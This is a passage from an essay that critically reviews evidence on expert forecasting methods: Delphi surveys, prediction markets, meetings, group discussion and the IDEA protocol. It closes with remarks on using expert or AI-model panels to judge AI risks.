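The missing explanations probably account for only part of the gap between Delphi and markets. The average error of the Delphi panels was 1.45 points smaller than that of the markets, but exchanging numbers and comments improved on the simple average by only 0.54 points. The rest of the gap may be due to chance or to other features of the markets, such as their size. Armstrong, Green and Graefe wrote in 2007 that a market needs many participants, and the markets in this experiment had between five and seven.

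The payments also differed, since members of the other groups won prizes as a team while traders competed with each other. Graefe thought the prizes might have favoured the other three methods, because people in ordinary meetings rarely receive money for accuracy, but he found little reason to worry in earlier research on payment. Rebecca Henry and Janet Sniezek found in 1993 that money made no difference to accuracy on almanac questions. Sarah Bonner and colleagues reviewed 131 laboratory experiments in a 2000 paper and found that payment improved performance in only about half of them, and less often on complex tasks.

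However, those studies mainly concern whether payment improves performance, not what happens when it rewards rivalry instead of cooperation. The traders' prizes were also small. In a market of five people, three won prizes, and the best trader received $2 more than the third-best. Each member of a winning five-person team received $10.

### Markets and Delphi on long-term questions

Graefe had already compared markets with Delphi outside the laboratory, in a field experiment called TechForX. In 2007, a project for the European Commission ran a Delphi survey on the future of creative industries such as publishing, music and video games. The project team asked when, if ever, each of 36 predictions would come true. It reached 1,111 people by email, and 288 took part. Participants could revise their answers at any time, so there were no separate rounds.

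Graefe turned five of the predictions into markets. One was that more than 20% of books would be sold in electronic form, and another was that more than 20% of citizens would have a presence in a virtual world such as Second Life. Each prediction had four contracts, for "up to 2010", "2011–2020", "later" and "never".

He invited 25 experts and 25 first-year students of information science in Karlsruhe to trade on separate platforms for two weeks. Eighteen experts and 20 students traded. None took part in the Delphi survey or saw its results before trading ended.

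Graefe used the Delphi results to set the value of the contracts, so that the winning traders could be paid without waiting until 2020. If 25% of the people who answered in the Delphi said that a prediction would come true by 2010, that contract was worth 25. The three traders with the most valuable holdings on each platform won €200, €100 and €50.

The prices on both platforms correlated at 0.6 with the Delphi results. Graefe and Weinhardt concluded in *Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets* that markets give similar results to Delphi and appear suitable for long-term forecasting.

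But the payment rule meant that traders earned money by predicting the Delphi results, even if they thought those results were wrong. Suppose a trader was sure that electronic books would take off by 2010, but thought that most Delphi participants expected it to happen later. The trader would make more money by buying "2011–2020". Traders knew this because the instructions explained that the Delphi results would decide the final values. If the Delphi participants were wrong, a market that matched their results perfectly would be just as wrong. The experiment tested whether the two methods agreed, not whether either was accurate. Graefe acknowledged that the Delphi results were not the "ultimate truth", but argued that agreement with an established method would support the use of markets.

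Even the traders' agreement with the Delphi survey is less impressive than it sounds. Delphi participants gave an average of about 50% to "2011–2020" and between 14 and 18% to each of the other three options. Graefe described this period as easy to judge, because long-term Delphi surveys usually place most developments 5 to 15 years ahead. A trader who always ranked "2011–2020" first and treated the other options as equally likely, without reading the predictions, would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the survey if the survey gave its five highest values to that period. Both groups of actual traders had lower correlations.

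The market prices were also far from the Delphi probabilities, differing by an average of 109% of the Delphi figure for the experts and 124% for the students. Both groups set prices too high where the Delphi figure was 11% or less and too low where it was 35% or more.

The experts were not significantly closer to the Delphi results than the students, although the two groups traded differently. Students placed four times as many orders, while the experts' orders were about 11% larger on average and varied more from topic to topic. Graefe took the size of an order as a sign of confidence, and concluded that experts traded on what they thought they knew while students "just traded". But he calculated size by multiplying the number of contracts by their price, so an order for 100 contracts at 50 counts as five times as large as one for 100 contracts at 10. His measure of confidence may therefore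 partly reflect price.

The periods ending in 2010 and 2020 are over, so researchers could now compare the Delphi results and both sets of market prices with what happened. But five predictions are too few to show much about which method is generally more accurate.

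## What does this mean for consulting experts?

Armstrong continued to advise against meetings after the experiment. In *Demand Forecasting*, a working paper on predicting sales, Green and Armstrong (2012) listed unstructured meetings among the methods to avoid, along with intuition, focus groups and data mining. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) told forecasters in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* not to combine forecasts in traditional group meetings.

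Their main evidence on Delphi was still Rowe and Wright's review. They counted all five comparisons in which the review had Delphi beating meetings, although Graefe and Armstrong had accepted only three of them in 2011.

Both papers also cite the 2011 experiment, the first as a study that found Delphi more accurate than prediction markets and the second as support for Delphi's record against surveys and meetings. Neither passage mentions that the overall differences were not significant. Armstrong had a reason to leave this out, since he opposes significance tests. In an experiment he and Green later cited, Blakeley McShane and David Gal showed researchers the results of a comparison between two drugs. When one drug was much better but the difference was not significant, nearly half said they would tell a patient that the drugs did not differ. But neither passage gives the size of the 2011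 experiment's effects or their uncertainty, which Armstrong wants researchers to report instead of significance.

The 2014 paper also states that it is hard to find a method as inaccurate as traditional meetings, citing Armstrong's 2006 article. In Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment, however, prediction markets were barely more accurate than meetings.

Green and Armstrong's best illustration of the trouble with meetings comes from Thailand. Armstrong attended a meeting at a consumer products company that officially expected a new advertising campaign to increase sales substantially. He asked the 20 managers for anonymous forecasts, each with a range that they were 95% sure would contain the result. None expected an appreciable increase, and the official forecast was above all 20 ranges. The story shows how much doubt people can keep to themselves in a meeting, although Green and Armstrong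 did not report what happened to sales.

The 2014 paper also has some evidence for discussion. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked experts to forecast the results of two government programmes. Compared with unaided judgment, Delphi reduced the average percentage error by 22%. Groups that interacted while working through similar past cases reduced it by 41%. The past cases may explain part of this gain, but probably not most of it. In *Forecasting methods and principles*, Armstrong and Green (2018) reported that, in the same research, the error fell by only 8% when experts used past cases independently, which is the standard method. But two programmes are too few to settle whether Delphi or discussion is better.

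By 2018, Armstrong and Green had changed how they presented their advice. They listed 15 individual evidence-based methods and told clients to ask for evidence if a forecaster proposed anything else. Meetings don't appear in any of their checklists, and they no longer cited the 2011 experiment. Asking for evidence is easier to defend than banning meetings, because it leaves room for a form of discussion that has done well in tests.

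### Do markets beat simply asking people?

The markets in the 2011 experiment had only five to seven traders. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested much larger markets in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to prediction markets or to prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly. Some poll participants worked alone and others in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

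Traders competed on earnings and poll members on Brier scores. In its simplest form, a Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets when Atanasov and colleagues used a statistical procedure to combine the forecasts. The procedure gave more weight to recent forecasts, so an estimate made before a ceasefire, for instance, counted for less once the ceasefire had begun. It also favored people who had been accurate on earlier questions and recalibrated the result, which usually means moving an overly cautious average closer to 0% or 100%.

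An average forecast can be too moderate when the forecasters know different things. Suppose five forecasters start at 50%, each finds a different clue, and each clue alone justifies raising the probability to 70%. The mean of their forecasts is 70%. But if the clues are independent, someone who knew all five should be almost 99% sure, because each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3. If all five had found the same clue, 70% would be right. Recalibrating the average can therefore partly make up for forecasters not sharing what they know, but the organiser has to know how far to move it.

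Organisers usually learn this from earlier questions with known answers, which they also need to identify accurate forecasters. A ministry that asks eight toxicologists about one new chemical has no such questions to draw on. It can take the mean or median of their answers, but it can't copy the procedure that beat the markets.

The polls had their biggest advantage over the markets early in questions that stayed open for a long time. This counts against using markets for distant events, although even the long questions in a tournament have to end within a few years. Penn Today reported that the comparison excluded the superforecasters, the tournament's most accurate participants, so the polls' advantage did not come from a few exceptional people.

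Prices can also miss some of what traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people trade on geopolitical events and state their own beliefs about them. Forecasts that combined prices with stated beliefs were significantly more accurate than prices alone. An organisation that already runs a market can therefore improve its forecasts by also asking the traders what they think. In the 2011 experiment, replacing the market price with the median of the traders' private estimates did not clearly help, but Dana and colleagues combined the two sources.

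### When does discussion help?

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested face-to-face discussion on a much larger scale than Graefe and Armstrong. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015, 5,180 audience members answered eight general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. A sixth person wrote down each answer but stayed out of the discussion. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

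The main analysis used the 280 groups of five with complete data. The average of the answers that four groups, or twenty people, agreed on after talking for a minute had an error 49% smaller than the average of the estimates all 1,400 people made before any discussion.

But the benefit appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of several separate groups. A single group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five private estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten private estimates. The single-group result is consistent with the 2011 experiment, where meetings did no better than a simple average of other students' private estimates.

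Navajas and colleagues explained this by looking at two kinds of error. The agreed answers were less biased than the average initial estimate, meaning they were less consistently too high or too low. Discussion also brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups' estimates further apart. Averaging over many groups removes the differences between groups, but it can't remove a bias they share.

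The dog example shows how this works. Suppose the true share of households with dogs is 33%. Without discussion, groups of five have averages that centre on 40%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. After discussion, their answers centre on 36% but have a standard deviation of 10. The typical error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of groups:

| Number of groups averaged | Typical error without discussion | Typical error after discussion |
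|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Very many | 7.0 | 3.0 |

With one group, discussion makes almost no difference. With four, it does better than any number of private estimates could.

Discussion made people more accurate than a second chance to think did alone. On the four questions that the groups did not discuss, averaging people's second estimates instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%. The groups' agreed answers were also more accurate than seven simple rules for combining the members' initial estimates, including taking the median and following the most confident person. In a second experiment with 100 students, participants said that they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. For instance, a group that can't remember how many goals were scored in a football tournament can estimate the number of matches and multiply it by the goals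 in a typical match.

These results count against a blanket rule to avoid discussion. The average of several discussions was no less accurate than the average of the private estimates. It would have been less accurate if talking only added social pressure. An organisation with 20 people could split them into four groups, have each group discuss the question separately, and average the four answers.

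They also support one of Armstrong's recommendations. The private estimates that people gave after the discussion were, on average, more accurate than the agreed answers, although this varied by question. This suggests that people should talk but not have to agree, which favours nominal groups over meetings. Taking the private estimates from different groups also helped. The average of just five people's revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial estimates.

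The audience had little reason to defer to a superior or argue for a number that suited them, so the experiment did not test the pressures that worried Armstrong most. The questions also tested general knowledge, like those in the 2011 experiment. The experiment therefore shows that brief conversations among equals can help, but not that a company's sales meeting will produce a good forecast.

### What if each expert knows something different?

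Governments and companies often use expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts when data are lacking. Suppose an agency wants to know the chance that a dam will overflow in any given year. The agency could hardly find out from a prediction market, because even 50 years without an overflow wouldn't show whether the annual chance was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000, and perhaps only a dozen people know enough to trade. Paying traders according to a separate panel's estimates, as Graefe did in his field experiment, would not solve the problem.

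The experts on the dam also know different things, unlike the students in the 2011 experiment. Suppose the dam overflows only if there is an extreme flood and a gate sticks. A hydrologist knows the annual chance of such a flood is 1%, but wrongly assumes the gate sticks only 2% of the time. The dam's operator knows the gate sticks 20% of the time, but wrongly assumes the annual chance of a flood is only 0.1%. Both multiply their two numbers and get 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The two correct numbers give 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

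No average of the two estimates can correct this error, because they are the same. A market would fail too, since both experts would agree with a price of 0.02% and neither would trade. Even a Delphi survey would fail if the administrator passed on only the numbers. The experts have to exchange reasons, either in the comments of a Delphi survey or in conversation.

The agency could also ask for the two parts separately and multiply the answers. Armstrong and Green recommend this kind of decomposition when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In one experiment they cite, some people estimated how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, while others estimated the quantities needed to calculate it. Across this and two similar studies, decomposition reduced errors by an average of 42%. But it works only if the organiser knows which parts matter. If nobody at the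 agency knows that the gate can stick, the agency won't ask about it.

In *Demand Forecasting II*, Armstrong and Green (2017) still recommended Delphi mainly for panels whose members have different relevant knowledge. The 2011 experiment can't confirm this advice because it had no such panels.

### Estimate, discuss and estimate again

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Anca Hanea and colleagues described in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2017, combines private estimates with discussion. Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers, discuss the reasons for their differences and give a second private estimate. Finally, the organiser combines the results. In the dam example, the operator can mention the gate during the discussion, and the hydrologist can take it into account in the second estimate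 without having to agree on a number with anyone.

This is close to a nominal group, so the earlier experiments offer some indirect evidence. In the 2011 experiment, nominal groups barely improved on the simple average of their members' prior estimates. In Buenos Aires, private estimates after a discussion were clearly more accurate than those before it. Neither experiment used experts with different specialities, for whom discussion should matter most.

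Organisers can also bias experts before discussion begins. In an experiment that Green and Armstrong cite, eight software experts estimated the costs of projects after learning what the customer expected to pay. Their estimates were eight times higher when the customer expected a high cost rather than a low one, even though the researchers had warned them to ignore this. An agency should therefore not tell its panel what answer it expects.

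Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Armstrong and Green cite a study of 22 economists whose 95% ranges contained the actual result only 57% of the time over 11 years. Armstrong and Green recommend asking experts to list reasons their forecasts might be wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong, Green and Graefe describe, people who wrote down reasons for and against their answers made 11% smaller errors.

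Discussion could make this overconfidence worse, because group members' answers move closer together. In Buenos Aires, the groups also moved further apart from each other, so close agreement within one group was a poor guide to another group's answer. An agency that can afford it should run two or more separate panels and compare their answers. If one panel settles on 1 in 500 and another on 1 in 5,000, the agency learns of a disagreement that it would have missed with a single panel.

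### Experts on AI

Questions about the risks of AI have many of the same features. The chance that an AI system will help criminals shut down a power grid depends on what the system can do, how well the grid's operators protect it and what the criminals want. Few people are experts on all three, so panel members need a way to share their reasoning, and the organiser may want to ask about each factor separately.

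For many of these questions, nobody can check the answers for years, if ever. If panel members' answers converge between rounds, this shows that the members influenced each other, but not that they became more accurate. Organisers can also ask the same experts about events in the next few months, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test, and score those answers. That would show who is good at short-term forecasts about AI, though they may not be good at judging distant risks.

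Some organisers may want to replace human experts with AI models, which are cheaper and always available, but discussion may not help models as it helps people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study of methods for supervising AI systems, used groups of three or four human judges and cited the Buenos Aires experiment as evidence that small groups can be enough. People corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker models did not. An organiser who uses a panel of models should therefore test, on questions with known answers, whether discussion improves their estimates.
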